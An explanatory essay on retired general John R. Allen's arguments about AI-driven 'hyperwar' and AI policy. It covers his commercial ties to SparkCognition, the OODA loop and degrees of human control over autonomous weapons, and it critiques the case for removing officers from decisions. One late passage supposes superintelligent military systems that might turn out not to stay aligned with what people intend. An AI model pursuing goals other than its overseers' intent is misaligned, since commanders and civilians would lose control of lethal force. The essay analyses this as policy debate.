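# John R. Allen on hyperwar and AI policy

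## Who Allen is and what he wrote about AI

John Rutherford Allen (born 1953) is a retired four-star general of the United States Marine Corps who has written about artificial intelligence since 2017. With the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, he argued that AI will speed up war until people make almost none of the decisions in the fighting, which they call hyperwar. With the political scientist Darrell West, he argued that public policy will determine whether AI does more good or more harm. These two bodies of work overlap in time, and there is a slight tension between them. When writing about war, Allen treats a person who must approve every action mostly as a source of delay, but when writing about civilian policy, he argues that governments ought to protect human oversight. Both ideas appear in a single report that West and Allen published in 2018.

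### Career

Allen graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1976 with a degree in operations analysis and served in the Marine Corps until 2013. From July 2011 to February 2013 he commanded both the US forces in Afghanistan and the NATO-led coalition there, the International Security Assistance Force. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences says in its profile *John Rutherford Allen* that the coalition included 50 nations and, at its peak, nearly 150,000 troops, and that Allen was the first Marine general to command a theater of war. From September 2014 until the autumn of 2015 he was President Obama's envoy to the coalition against Islamic State, which grew to 65 members.

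Some of Allen's later examples came from those wars. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, he and Husain cited two early forms of the weapons they expected: small commercial drones that fighters had turned into flying bombs in Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen, and quadcopters from which Islamic State dropped grenades in Iraq. None of these ran on AI, but Allen and Husain argued that the next ones probably would.

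In November 2017 Allen became president of the Brookings Institution, a large policy research institute in Washington where he had been a fellow. He resigned in June 2022 during a federal investigation into whether he had illegally lobbied for Qatar, which he denied. The Justice Department closed the case in January 2023 without charges, as Suderman and Mustian (2023) reported in *Feds drop lobbying probe of retired general, lawyer says*.

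Since 2023 he has been a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. He also advises Microsoft on strategy and sits on two of its advisory councils. In September 2024 the GLOBSEC US Foundation, an arm of the European security think tank GLOBSEC, announced that he would lead its new GeoTech Center with Microsoft's support. The center's goals are for Europe to build and adopt critical technologies faster and to narrow the technology gap with the United States. He was still its director in 2026, according to the foundation's account of *The Prague GeoTech Summit at GLOBSEC Forum 2026*.

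### The co-authors, and who was selling what

Husain founded SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas, and was its chief executive when he and Allen wrote about hyperwar. He also became the founding chief executive of SkyGrid, which the Milken Institute's profile *Amir Husain* describes as a joint venture of Boeing and SparkCognition to build an operating system for aviation. In an August 2017 interview with the defense technology outlet C4ISRNET, Husain said he had spent years working on autonomous attack and defense software in cybersecurity before he met Allen. The two men had been thinking separately about autonomy in war, Allen as a strategist and Husain as an engineer.

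Allen and Husain were also colleagues by then. SparkCognition (2016) announced on June 21, 2016 that Allen had joined its board of directors, about a year before he and Husain published their first essay on hyperwar. In July 2019, Censer wrote in *SparkCognition names Work to advisory board* that Allen had been a member for several years. The company later changed its name to Avathon, and its undated *Board Members* list includes both men.

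When Allen joined, SparkCognition mainly sold software that protected networks and industrial equipment, and his statement at the time was about cyber threats to infrastructure. Its military business came later and grew. In 2018 the company put defense first among its three fields, ahead of industrial equipment and finance. In 2019 it recruited Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as an adviser. The announcement, carried by Defence Industries as *Former Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert O. Work Joins SparkCognition Advisory Board*, quotes Husain as saying Work would "further refine our concept of Hyperwar". The company then set up a wholly owned subsidiary to sell AI, including autonomy technology, to government agencies. GovCon Wire's *SparkCognition Launches Government-Focused AI Subsidiary With DoD Vets as Board Members* lists Allen, Husain and Work among the subsidiary's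 directors.

Allen and Husain had a direct commercial interest in what they recommended. While they were urging the United States to adopt military AI quickly, Husain ran SparkCognition, which sold AI for defense, and Allen helped govern it. The company gave no figure for pay or shares when it announced Allen's appointment, so the size of his personal stake is unclear. He has other ties to the industry. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he has a share in five AI-related patents and has advised several technology start-ups.

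The two men also took the argument to the people who buy such systems. In a publication from the National Defense University's press, Husain recalled "hundreds of interactions" in which he and Allen had pressed it on defense professionals, policymakers, national leaders and industry executives (NDU Press, 2021). They did not always disclose that Allen sat on SparkCognition's board. The author note to their 2018 article in *Proceedings*, the Naval Institute's magazine, includes his board seat. The biographies for *AI Will Change War*, a Defense Department session where both men spoke (Allen and Husain, 2021), name SparkCognition for Husain but list only Brookings and his military commands for Allen.

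The authors stood to gain if the Pentagon believed their forecasts, so the forecasts deserve the same checking as any seller's. This doesn't make the argument wrong. Checking matters most for the claims that readers have to take on the authors' authority, such as how soon autonomous systems will outperform soldiers, or how little China and Russia will hesitate to use them.

West taught political science and public policy at Brown University (*Pivotal Decisions Made Along the Way*, Los Angeles Review of Books) before moving to Brookings. He was vice president and director of Governance Studies there when Brookings (2021) held a public conversation on the book he wrote with Allen. Brookings had no AI products to sell, but Allen held his SparkCognition seat while he was writing with West, too.

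### The texts in order

Six publications carry most of what Allen has had to say about AI.

- "On Hyperwar", an essay with Husain in *Proceedings* (July 2017), uses short imagined battle scenes to argue that AI is about to change war as much as cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg once did.
- *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, a Brookings report of April 24, 2018 by West and Allen (2018), surveys AI in finance, national security, health care, criminal justice, transport and cities, and makes nine recommendations to policymakers.
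- *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, again with Husain (*Proceedings*, August 2018), argues that money, talent and software will count for more than population in military strength, to the benefit of small rich states and of insurgents.
- *Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century* (November 2018) is a collection of essays by Husain, Allen and others on the military, technical and ethical sides of the idea.
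- *Turning Point: Policymaking in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the book by West and Allen (2020), came out on July 28, 2020 and sets out a program for governing civilian AI.
- *Future War and the Defence of Europe* (Oxford University Press, 2021), with the retired US Army general Ben Hodges and the strategist Julian Lindley-French, turns to Europe's ability to defend itself, and has since appeared in German, Romanian and Ukrainian.

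*Hyperwar* is closer to a company publication than its list of contributors might suggest. The library record for Husain (2018) lists SparkCognition Press as the publisher, and the company released the book at its own annual conference (SparkCognition, 2018). Five of the eight contributors named in the company's announcement, including Husain and Allen, held posts at SparkCognition. A sixth, Work, became an adviser to the company the next year, and a year after that he gave one of the four endorsements Brookings printed for *Turning Point*. The other two, Paul Scharre and Jim Townsend, were at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had also written *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons.

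### The OODA loop

Nearly everything Allen and Husain wrote about war relies on the OODA loop, a military theory from US Air Force colonel John Boyd. He described fighting as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts.

For example, two fighter pilots meet in the air. One sees the other aircraft (observe) and works out that it is hostile, turning left, and going too fast to turn tightly (orient). He decides to cut across the inside of the turn (decide) and pulls the stick (act). That move changes the situation for both pilots, so both have to start again.

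If he gets through the whole cycle in two seconds and his opponent needs six, he will have maneuvered twice and be making his third move by the time the opponent carries out his first decision. That decision may have been sound for the positions six seconds earlier, but the aircraft have since moved. The opponent observes again, falls behind again, and may never act on a picture that is still accurate. Zager and Zager (2017), who apply the loop to computer security in *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*, quote a security executive who says that the side that keeps reacting finds its own loop getting slower.

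Allen mainly takes Boyd's lesson about speed. West and Allen called warfare "a time competitive process" in 2018 and argued that the side that decides and moves fastest will generally win. At the 2021 Defense Department session, Allen went further and said that moving through Boyd's loop rapidly can drive an opponent to moral collapse.

Boyd's loop is about more than speed, though. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA Loop*, stresses the second step, orienting, which means making sense of what one has observed. Johnson ties it to the perception, emotion and rules of thumb that people bring to a confusing situation, and these may be lost in automation. In the dogfight, two seconds is an advantage only if the pilot has read the turn correctly.

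### Three degrees of human control

If software takes over part of the loop, it matters which steps it takes and what is left for a person to do. In an invented example, an air-defense battery guards an airbase with a radar, a computer and a rack of interceptor missiles. The radar detects an incoming missile 20 kilometers away, flying at 250 meters per second, so it will arrive in 80 seconds. An interceptor has to launch at least 20 seconds before that, which leaves the defenders 60 seconds to observe, orient, decide and act. The battery has a switch with three settings.

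With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. The computer tracks the missile, labels it hostile and proposes a shot, then waits for an officer to press the button. Until then it provides only decision support, which means it sorts information or proposes courses of action and leaves the choice to a person. Suppose the officer has one minute to respond and needs 15 seconds to check and approve each shot. She has time to spare against one missile, but if ten arrive together she can approve only four shots, and six missiles get through even if every interceptor hits. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, published in The Cipher Brief, calls this approval step a human gate and treats the person as the limit on the system's speed. Its argument covers only decisions where the gap in speed between attack and defense is becoming decisive. For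 most defense work, it argues that a person should continue to decide.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The computer fires at every track it classes as hostile unless the officer presses a button to cancel. All ten missiles now get an interceptor in time, but the battery also fires if the officer does nothing. Suppose one of the ten tracks is really a friendly jet returning with a dead radio, and the officer has only two seconds to spot the error between the computer's classification and the launch. She could check four tracks properly in the first setting but can't check even one here, although she still has full authority to stop the shot.

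In the last setting, the person supplies only the commander's intent, a statement of an operation's goal and limits within which subordinates choose the means. In the morning, the base commander enters three rules: the battery must protect the runway before the fuel depot, never fire into the civilian air corridor, and keep a third of its interceptors in reserve. The software then chooses the targets, their order and when to fire, and no one watches the individual shots. Armies have long given human subordinates orders in this form, but a lieutenant can ask what an order means and will probably notice when events have made it absurd. The battery applies the three rules as entered, even in cases the commander did not foresee.

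An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The battery fits this definition on the setting where the officer watches and the one where the commander has only set the intent, but not on the setting where the officer has to approve each launch. The hardware is the same on every setting, so an inspector could not tell by looking at the launcher whether the weapon was autonomous.

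Husain put most of hyperwar at the far end of this range. He told C4ISRNET in 2017 that the loop would become so tight that keeping people in it would be almost impossible in most places, while "commanders can continue to supply intent". In an extract from his 2018 book with Allen, *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, people likewise give "broad, high-level inputs" and machines make thousands of individual decisions. But in the C4ISRNET interview Husain also expected that pulling the trigger might still require a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and in low-intensity conflict, and he thought people would still decide whether to start a war.

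## What hyperwar means and whether the argument for it holds

Allen and Husain note that during the Second World War "hyperwar" meant a war that spanned the globe and ran in many theaters at once. In "On Hyperwar" (U.S. Naval Institute, 2017), they kept the idea of many things happening at the same time but put speed at the center. Over the next four years the two men, and Allen in particular, defined the word in ways that aren't equivalent, so an argument that works for one definition can fail for another.

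### Three definitions

The 2017 essay gives the strict definition of hyperwar, a type of conflict where "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. The definition is about who decides, and speed follows from it because a loop with no people in it can run almost instantly.

Allen gave a looser definition in July 2020, when he discussed *Turning Point* on the Brookings Institution podcast *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* He described hyperwar as conflict so fast that having a human in the loop slows a side down and puts it at a disadvantage. By this definition, a war could count as hyperwar even if people were still making every decision and losing because of it.

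At the December 2021 Defense Department session with Husain, Allen defined hyperwar even more loosely, as the acceleration of conflict through advanced and advancing technologies. This definition doesn't require humans to leave the decision loop, or a side to lose because it keeps them there.

Some invented cases show how far apart the three are.

| Case | Strict | Disadvantage | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
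| An air-defense battery fires by itself at ten incoming missiles | Yes, for that engagement | Yes | Yes |
| An officer approves each shot, and six of the ten missiles get through | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software cuts the work on a target list from a day to an hour, and people approve every target | No | Only if the enemy gains by skipping approval | Yes |
| Tank units with radios outrun an army that relies on messengers | No | No | Yes |
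| Unmanned submarines hunt each other for weeks without contacting anyone | Yes | No, if a person would have had time to decide | Doubtful |

The tanks with radios are more or less the Blitzkrieg, which Allen and Husain list among the earlier revolutions in warfare, so the acceleration definition doesn't distinguish their revolution from a previous one. It is also the easiest definition to satisfy. New military technology nearly always speeds something up, so almost any modern war will count as hyperwar under it. The forecast was startling under the strict definition, and a war that is merely faster than the last does little to confirm that forecast.

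The meaning of hyperwar shifted back and forth between stricter and looser versions. In their 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Allen and Husain wrote that hyperwar is "not defined by autonomous weapons alone", and that its speed comes in almost equal parts from AI that analyzes intelligence and AI that supports commanders' decisions. In November 2021, *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (Husain, 2021) returned close to the strict version, describing conflict so automated that it would eventually minimize human control over most decisions. Allen gave his loosest definition a month later.

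Allen's 2020 interview contains the same inconsistency. Right after defining hyperwar, he described a commander whom the military has picked early and trained to be comfortable choosing quickly among options from AI. That officer still makes the decision, so this isn't hyperwar on the strict definition.

Even the strict definition allows for some human decisions, because it includes the word "almost". The 2017 essay includes a story set in May 2027 aboard a fictional destroyer, the USS *Infinity*, which comes under attack from a swarm of drones. The captain makes one decision, releasing the ship's own defensive drones with a sweep of his hand in virtual reality, and the drones then make thousands of decisions as they fight the battle.

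### The four changes Allen and Husain expected

The first is an almost unlimited capacity to command. Each decision takes an officer time and attention, and officers eventually need rest. Software doesn't tire and is easy to copy, so an army could run as many automated decision-makers as it has computers for. Allen and Husain call this an "infinite supply" of decision-making, from the tactical level up to the strategic. But copies share their mistakes. If one copy mistakes a decoy for a missile, a thousand others looking at similar data will too, whereas a thousand officers would probably not all make that mistake.

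Their next claim, about concurrent action, rests on the old principle that a small force can beat a larger one if it is stronger where and when they fight. Suppose 100 drones face 300 defenders spread evenly over ten posts. The drones outnumber the defenders 100 to 30 at any post they attack together. If they can gather, strike and scatter within ten minutes, and help takes twenty minutes to arrive, the defenders can't use their greater numbers, and the drones can repeat the attack elsewhere.

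Planning such a raid means working out how the enemy could reinforce each post, which unit should hit what, and how everyone gets away. Human staffs are slow at this, and Allen and Husain expect machines to coordinate all the sensors and weapons at once. Husain later sketched a method in which an AI would divide the battlefield into a grid, compare the two sides' strength in every cell, and play against itself millions of times to get better at the comparison. He concluded that a small force under AI control "could always outmaneuver and outmass" a much larger conventional one at critical points. "Always" is too strong, because the enemy's decision loop may not be much slower, and the drones still have to fly to the post, however quickly the software picks it.

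The logistics claim is the weakest of the four. Allen and Husain wrote that autonomous machines will need mainly energy and ammunition, and little while idle. Nobody has to feed them or send a medical team when one is hit. A larger share of the force can therefore fight instead of supporting the fighters, which soldiers call a better "teeth to tail" ratio.

Drones do reduce the need for food, shelter and medical evacuation, but much of the logistical burden shifts to keeping them powered and replacing them. If a small quadcopter flies for 30 minutes on a charge, keeping 100 of them in the air around the clock takes 4,800 charged batteries a day, along with generators, fuel for the generators, and people to swap the batteries. A force that treats its drones as expendable also has to keep shipping new ones. Allen's own account of military maintenance in the 2020 interview relies heavily on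 logistical support. An aircraft detects a fault in flight and reports it, so the ground crew has the right parts and manual pages by the time it lands. AI makes the crew quicker, but the military still needs the crew and the parts, as well as the fuel and tank ammunition that Allen wants AI to send forward in time.

Allen and Husain are right that jamming is less effective against a drone that decides for itself than against one that depends on a radio link to its pilot. But the swarm they imagine shares data among its members, and with central computers when it can reach them, so a jammer could still attack those links. In 2018 they described how Russian forces in Syria defeated 13 drones at Hmeymim air base with antiaircraft guns and electronic warfare. They doubted that a single AI was coordinating those drones, and wondered how the base would have fared against a larger and smarter attack.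 That is a fair question, but an army that expects jamming has to bring equipment and specialists to deal with it, which adds to its logistics.

The last feature is instant adaptation. A human pilot takes years to train, and that skill is lost when the pilot dies. Once an AI has learned to fly a mission, in the real world or in a simulator, its operators can copy what it learned into every aircraft of the type. They can also swap one neural network for another, so a drone that attacked air defenses on one sortie can fight other aircraft on the next. Husain told C4ISRNET that this would shrink the advantage the United States gets from expensive training. The claim holds for software, but new software doesn't give the drone a different radar or missile. Copying would also spread habits that work only in the simulator to the whole fleet, as quickly as it spreads good ones.

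### The argument for taking people out

Allen and Husain never set out their case as a formal argument, but it runs roughly like this:

- War rewards the side that decides faster.
- Machines decide faster than people.
- Rivals will use such machines.
- So people will have to leave the loop, or their side will lose.

Allen added in 2020 that the point about speed, which he had already made with West, often holds regardless of the size of the armies. The 2017 essay supports the point with two stories, but they are less helpful than they look. In one, set in January 2018, a swarm cripples a destroyer whose sailors can't react in time, and the captain orders his crew to abandon ship. In the other, the *Infinity* survives a similar attack. But hackers had already blinded the first ship and locked its crew out of most of its weapons, while the *Infinity* has working sensors, defensive drones, and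 software that stops the hackers. Even a crew that decided instantly would have been in deep trouble on the first ship.

How much a side gains from faster decisions depends on how much of its loop it spends deciding. Suppose a unit needs ten minutes for a full loop: finding a target, identifying it, choosing what to do, and getting a weapon there. Deciding takes three of those minutes. If a machine cuts them to zero, the loop still takes seven minutes, a saving of only 30 percent, and the unit completes about eight and a half loops an hour instead of six. That gain is useful but far short of reducing the loop to nothing. Halving the other seven minutes would save more, three and a half minutes, and the officer could still make every decision.

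In missile defense, by contrast, if software needs five seconds to track a missile and prepare a shot, and an officer needs another fifteen to approve it, removing the approval step makes the cycle four times as fast. So the argument is strong where human approval takes up most of the available time, and much weaker where the army is mostly waiting for trucks, aircraft or information.

The Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* warns that the American military's pursuit of speed and efficiency could make its forces brittle and undermine trust almost irreversibly.

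The easiest step in the argument to accept is that machines decide faster than people, at least for tasks with a clear goal. Husain's evidence includes AlphaDogfight, a 2020 contest in simulated air combat in which an AI beat a human F-16 pilot, and work at SparkCognition on when an aircraft should abort its takeoff. He reports that the company's AI beat people on both timing and accuracy. He was selling the technology, and he admits that observers questioned whether the dogfight's rules were fair, but the general point hardly depends on either case. Deciding faster doesn't show that a machine has understood the situation.

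### The tired judges

In their 2017 essay, Allen and Husain also gave poor evidence of human limits. They wrote that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had shown how a lack of glucose could cause judges to decide appeals incorrectly, and added that machines don't have this problem.

The study behind this is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which Kahneman edited for the journal and then popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. It covers 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, most of them on parole requests. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and nearly zero by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 percent after the break.

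Danziger and colleagues did not measure glucose, and they said they couldn't separate the effect of food from rest or a better mood. They also had no way to tell which rulings were correct, so the study can't show that tired judges decided incorrectly. They noted that the drop looks steeper in their graph than it was in most cases. The graph covers 95 percent of the cases in each session, and if it covered only 80 percent, the fall would be about 45 points.

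Fatigue may not have caused the pattern at all. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and found that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but they did not report how large the remaining decline was.

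Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same curve. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. A sensible judge with five minutes left before lunch won't start a case that looks long. In Glöckner's simulation, 12 percent of the favorable cases would fit into those five minutes, compared with 46 percent of the unfavorable ones. So the last rulings before a break are mostly refusals, and the longer cases wait until after it. This explanation requires the judge, or a clerk, to guess roughly how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges had no details in advance.

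The size of the effect is also suspicious. Glöckner puts it at 1.96 standard deviations, while a 23-laboratory experiment on mental depletion with 2,142 participants found an effect of 0.04. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued in Nautilus that psychologists should dismiss the finding as impossible. If hunger affected people this much, he wrote, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

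Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, found that writers on AI in law keep citing the parole study of hungry judges to make automation look urgent, and argued that they should stop. Allen and Husain used the study in the same way for war. Their broader claim that people tire doesn't depend on it. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, for instance, looks at bank credit officers whose cases arrive through an electronic queue, which rules out the objection about case order. But fatigue builds up over a shift, so it is a reason to give military officers rest, or software to help them through a long night. It has little bearing on an attack that is over in two minutes.

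### Whether people have to leave the loop

Allen and Husain wrote in 2017 that near-peer opponents were investing heavily in AI and already had some AI-powered weapons, such as cruise missiles. Heavy investment shows that a rival wants military AI, but not that its generals want to give up control over it. They too have to worry about weapons that hit the wrong target, and they could spend the same money on software that leaves the choice to an officer.

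Allen and Husain are right, though, that if a rival does send a fast autonomous swarm, approving each shot separately soon becomes impractical. In a hypothetical attack, 60 drones will arrive within 120 seconds, and an officer needs 30 seconds to check and approve each shot. One officer can approve four shots before the drones arrive, so the base needs 15 officers working in parallel to approve a shot at every drone. With 600 drones, it would need 150 officers.

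But one officer could also use those 30 seconds to authorize a single plan for all 60 drones. The plan might allow the battery to fire at anything small and low that approaches from the east, forbid it to fire at anything that sends a friendly signal, and expire after two minutes. The officer would still decide whether to fight, against what, and for how long, but she would not check each target, so she would lose the chance to spot a friendly aircraft with a dead radio.

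So the premises support a weaker conclusion than the strict definition suggests. In the fastest fights, people can't approve every action and have to make their decisions earlier and in bulk, but human decisions don't necessarily disappear from most of the war. The captain of the *Infinity* works in much this way, and Husain seemed to accept the point when he told C4ISRNET that victory would depend on the right balance between people and machines. He said that giving up too much human control too soon would compromise safety, while keeping too much would leave a side vulnerable to faster enemies.

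### War's nature, and chance

Military theorists often separate the nature of war, which they take to be permanent, from its character, which changes with weapons and societies. Allen and Husain wrote in 2017 that hyperwar reopens the debate over this distinction, but they did not take a side. By 2021 Allen was talking about how war's nature and character might blend as autonomous systems enter what had been a human domain.

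Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine officer at the National Defense University, cited "On Hyperwar" within months of its publication in the US Army War College's *Parameters Winter 2017* (2017). He drew on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who described war as a shifting mix of passion, chance and political reason. Hoffman expected AI to affect all three. Machines would remove some of the friction in battle because they don't get tired or frightened. But they would add new friction through mechanical failures, degrading algorithms, unintended learned behavior and enemy efforts to confuse them.

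His main worry about hyperwar was political. He asked whether civilian leaders still direct a war when decisions happen in an instant, or whether they have handed that role to machines. He thought that such speed could weaken political control by forcing leaders to delegate in advance. But he concluded that war will remain politically directed violence, full of friction, as long as people direct wars, write the code, and field and maintain the machines.

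The historian Williamson Murray, whom Hoffman quotes, denied that any amount of computing power could anticipate how an enemy will adapt. Robert Work, who would later advise SparkCognition, said in 2017 that he was starting to believe AI would change the nature of war itself. The disagreement is partly about the word "nature". Emile Simpson pointed out in the same issue of *Parameters* that Clausewitz himself wrote that war's nature changes somewhat in every case. What theorists call the change matters less than whether elected leaders can still stop or redirect a war once machines are fighting it.

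The Marine Corps, Allen's own service, has long taught that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation," a line *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes from the Corps manual *Warfighting*. C4ISRNET raised a similar point with Husain in 2017, asking whether hyperwar would make Clausewitz's picture of war as a gamble obsolete. He said that it would not, that war would still be about probabilities, and that AI would help commanders make good outcomes more likely.

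This claim is more modest than the "perfect coordination" that he and Allen had promised a month earlier, and easier to defend. Even if it is true, much can still go wrong. Hoffman gives the example of an enemy compromising a headquarters' databases, which makes the leaders there more likely to miscalculate. They also have less time to notice the problem when their decision loop runs faster.

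## Whether armed forces should adopt AI quickly, and what control humans keep

Allen wants the United States to adopt military AI early because its rivals are already funding it and he thinks a side can lose simply by being slower. His advice doesn't depend on war ever becoming fully automatic.

### The case for early adoption

Allen made this case most directly at the December 2021 session he and Husain gave for the Defense Department. He granted that automated weapons raise a moral dilemma, but said that adversaries are investing heavily in them anyway. According to the organizers' summary, he expected that if the United States lagged behind, it would decide and adapt more slowly, suffer strategic surprise more often and hit its targets less accurately. He thought history supported this.

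Only some of the problems Allen lists come from slow decisions. Surprise and poor aim come mostly from poor information, and an army can use AI to sort satellite images or guide a missile while an officer still approves every shot. These problems are a reason to buy better sensors and decision support, but they have little to do with whether humans should approve each shot.

The history also supports Allen's argument less clearly than he suggests. He and Husain count Blitzkrieg among their precedents, but it rewarded skilled use of tanks rather than early adoption. Britain and France fielded tanks in large numbers in the First World War, when Germany had only a handful, and the peace treaty then barred Germany from having any. In 1940 Germany used tanks better than either of them and overran France in six weeks.

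Adopting AI first is worth less if other armed forces can copy it quickly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI based on commercial technology will probably spread fast between armed forces, which makes an early lead hard to keep. Allen and Husain also assume that AI is easy to copy when they warn about what rivals could do.

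### Population, deterrence and Europe

Planners have long estimated a country's military power by counting the people fit to serve. In their 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Allen and Husain argued that this count will matter less once machines can do soldiers' work. They pointed to the influence that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, two small, rich countries, already had, and imagined barely manned fleets with aircraft built in robotic factories.

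They expected other winners too: insurgents with cheap commercial drones, regional powers with nuclear weapons, and large states that can put new software into old equipment, as China was doing with fighter jets from the 1950s and 1960s. But some of these winners would gain at each other's expense. Insurgents would lose little ground to rich states if cheap parts and free software were enough, but they would stay behind if success depended on money and talent. The most likely loser is a country, such as the United States, whose lead depends on expensive ships and highly trained crews. Adopting AI early would not necessarily restore that lead.

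The population claim is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's experience. Ukraine has built one of the largest drone forces in the world, yet in April 2024 it lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 because it was short of soldiers. Most of its drones still need crews, so Allen and Husain could reply that their claim has not yet been properly tested. CNAS's *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018), published in the same month as their article, argued more modestly that the choices smaller countries make about AI will affect their own power and status, and that claim holds up better.

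Husain, speaking for himself to C4ISRNET in 2017, extended the argument to deterrence. A missile force deters an enemy if enough missiles would get through the enemy's defenses. Suppose ten have to get through. If the defenses stop half, the country needs 20 missiles. If AI guidance helps the missiles evade the defenses, so that only a fifth are stopped, it needs 13. If AI helps the defender instead, and nine in ten are stopped, it needs 100. Husain argued that old estimates of how many missiles are enough become unreliable once both sides use AI. He didn't discuss how a government might respond to that uncertainty, and one obvious response is to build many more missiles.

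Allen also led a study of NATO's future for GLOBSEC, which warned that the next world war could be a hyperwar, according to MeriTalk (2018). In *Future war and the defence of Europe*, Allen, Hodges and Lindley-French (2021) argued that American forces were so overstretched that Europe could no longer assume they would always be there. They called for a European force that could respond first to a major attack on land, at sea, in space or in cyberspace. They also wanted NATO to consider "digital deterrence", combining conventional, digital and nuclear means, instead of matching Russia's short- and intermediate-range nuclear weapons.

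According to the College of Europe's *Future War and the Defence of Europe*, their book names the proposed force E-Force and calls for governments to build it in partnership with technology companies. A companion piece, *The future of war and defence in Europe* (Oxford University Press, 2021), adds that Europe should keep talking to its adversaries while it arms.

The 2021 article doesn't specify who in such a force would authorize a shot. That question came up in October 2022 at a conference that Lindley-French's network, The Alphen Group, organized with Wilton Park, a British government conference center. Wilton Park's *The Future War and Deterrence Conference* (2022) called for an urgent debate on the role of human decision-makers, because by 2035 machines might be able to decide on attack and defense by themselves, and enemies might not share the same ethical limits. The conference's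 backers included Helsing, Airbus and BAE Systems, all of which sell military technology.

### Allen's firewall

In his 2020 interview on the Brookings Institution podcast, Allen proposed a firewall for military AI between the use of combat power and all other functions, including medicine, maintenance, supply and traffic management. He saw little dispute about using AI to support these other functions.

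Allen's main example was an aircraft that reports its faults in flight, so that mechanics are ready when it lands. The plane flies again sooner, and the pilot is safer because the crew replaces the part before it fails. If the software is wrong, a mechanic inspects a working part and loses perhaps an hour.

The firewall matters most where software shapes a commander's decisions, and it is hardest to locate there. Software that predicts how much ammunition a tank battle will use belongs to supply, but Allen wanted commanders to rely on that forecast when they choose a course of action. He also wanted AI to gather intelligence, filter out what the commander doesn't need and propose what to do. He returned to the firewall only when he discussed acting, the last step of the loop. On that reading, software that picks a building out of satellite images and puts it at the top of a target list is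 still on the support side, because a person orders the strike. Yet by then the software has done much to determine which building gets hit, and the officer can't inspect how it made that choice.

### The officer who must choose quickly

Allen would put his specially trained commander at that last step, someone comfortable deciding fast and "accepting these courses of action" from AI. AI that builds courses of action is already in development. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a system meant to build them at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025.

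This arrangement is formally human control, so it falls outside strict hyperwar, and it seems to meet West and Allen's 2018 call for human oversight. But the officer has control in practice only if she would stop a bad proposal. To do that, she needs time to examine it and a source of information other than the software that made it. Allen talks about comfort and speed, but his description provides for neither the time nor the other source.

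Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, give a reason to worry about this. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is clearly wrong, and they cite research in high-stakes settings that puts the rate of acceptance at 60 to 80 percent. Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals in a night and five are bad. If the officer accepts bad proposals at that rate, three or four of the five get through, and every one of them has her signature. (Trained officers might do better than the people in those studies, or worse if they have trained mainly for speed.)

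Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also expect the problem to grow, because officers develop judgment through practice, and those who mostly approve the machine's advice get less of it. If every headquarters uses similar models, there may be nobody left to notice what the models miss. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to write out their reasoning, teams to argue against the machine's advice, and staffs to keep a way of working without the machine.

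Training can make officers more or less willing to reject a machine's advice. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, want AI to play the enemy in exercises, so that young officers face an opponent that adapts. Like Allen, they would start early and use AI heavily. But their officers would practice outwitting a machine, which prepares them better to reject its advice than practice in accepting it would.

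A 2019 article from the U.S. Naval Institute that builds on Allen and Husain's idea illustrates how little the officer's role could come to involve. In its fictional war, the US defense secretary wears a helmet that feeds her data about the fighting, but she has secretly muted it. She looks at alpine meadows and lets the battle networks work, because no human could make sense of so much data quickly. She remains in charge throughout and could presumably unmute the helmet.

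The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), argued that better AI makes people more important in war because it makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and of judgment about what is worth doing. A model might estimate a 90 percent chance that a building holds a missile crew, but someone still has to decide, based on the law and the purpose of the war, whether to accept a 10 percent chance of killing civilians.

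Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects people to run out of time to answer such questions. He predicts that after 2030 any country that keeps humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose. This is hyperwar in nearly the strict sense, at least for the decisive early battles. But his forecast depends on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 even on pessimistic assumptions. When he looks beyond that to superintelligence, he also assumes that the systems stay aligned, meaning that they keep doing what people intend. Much depends on that assumption, because it would be very dangerous to discover during a war that it was false.

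Even Lacey wants officers to understand war as deeply as possible, because their statement of intent may be the last thing they contribute before the machines start fighting. A human commander would still have to answer Goldfarb and Lindsay's question about civilians, but she would have to do it in advance, for buildings she has never seen.

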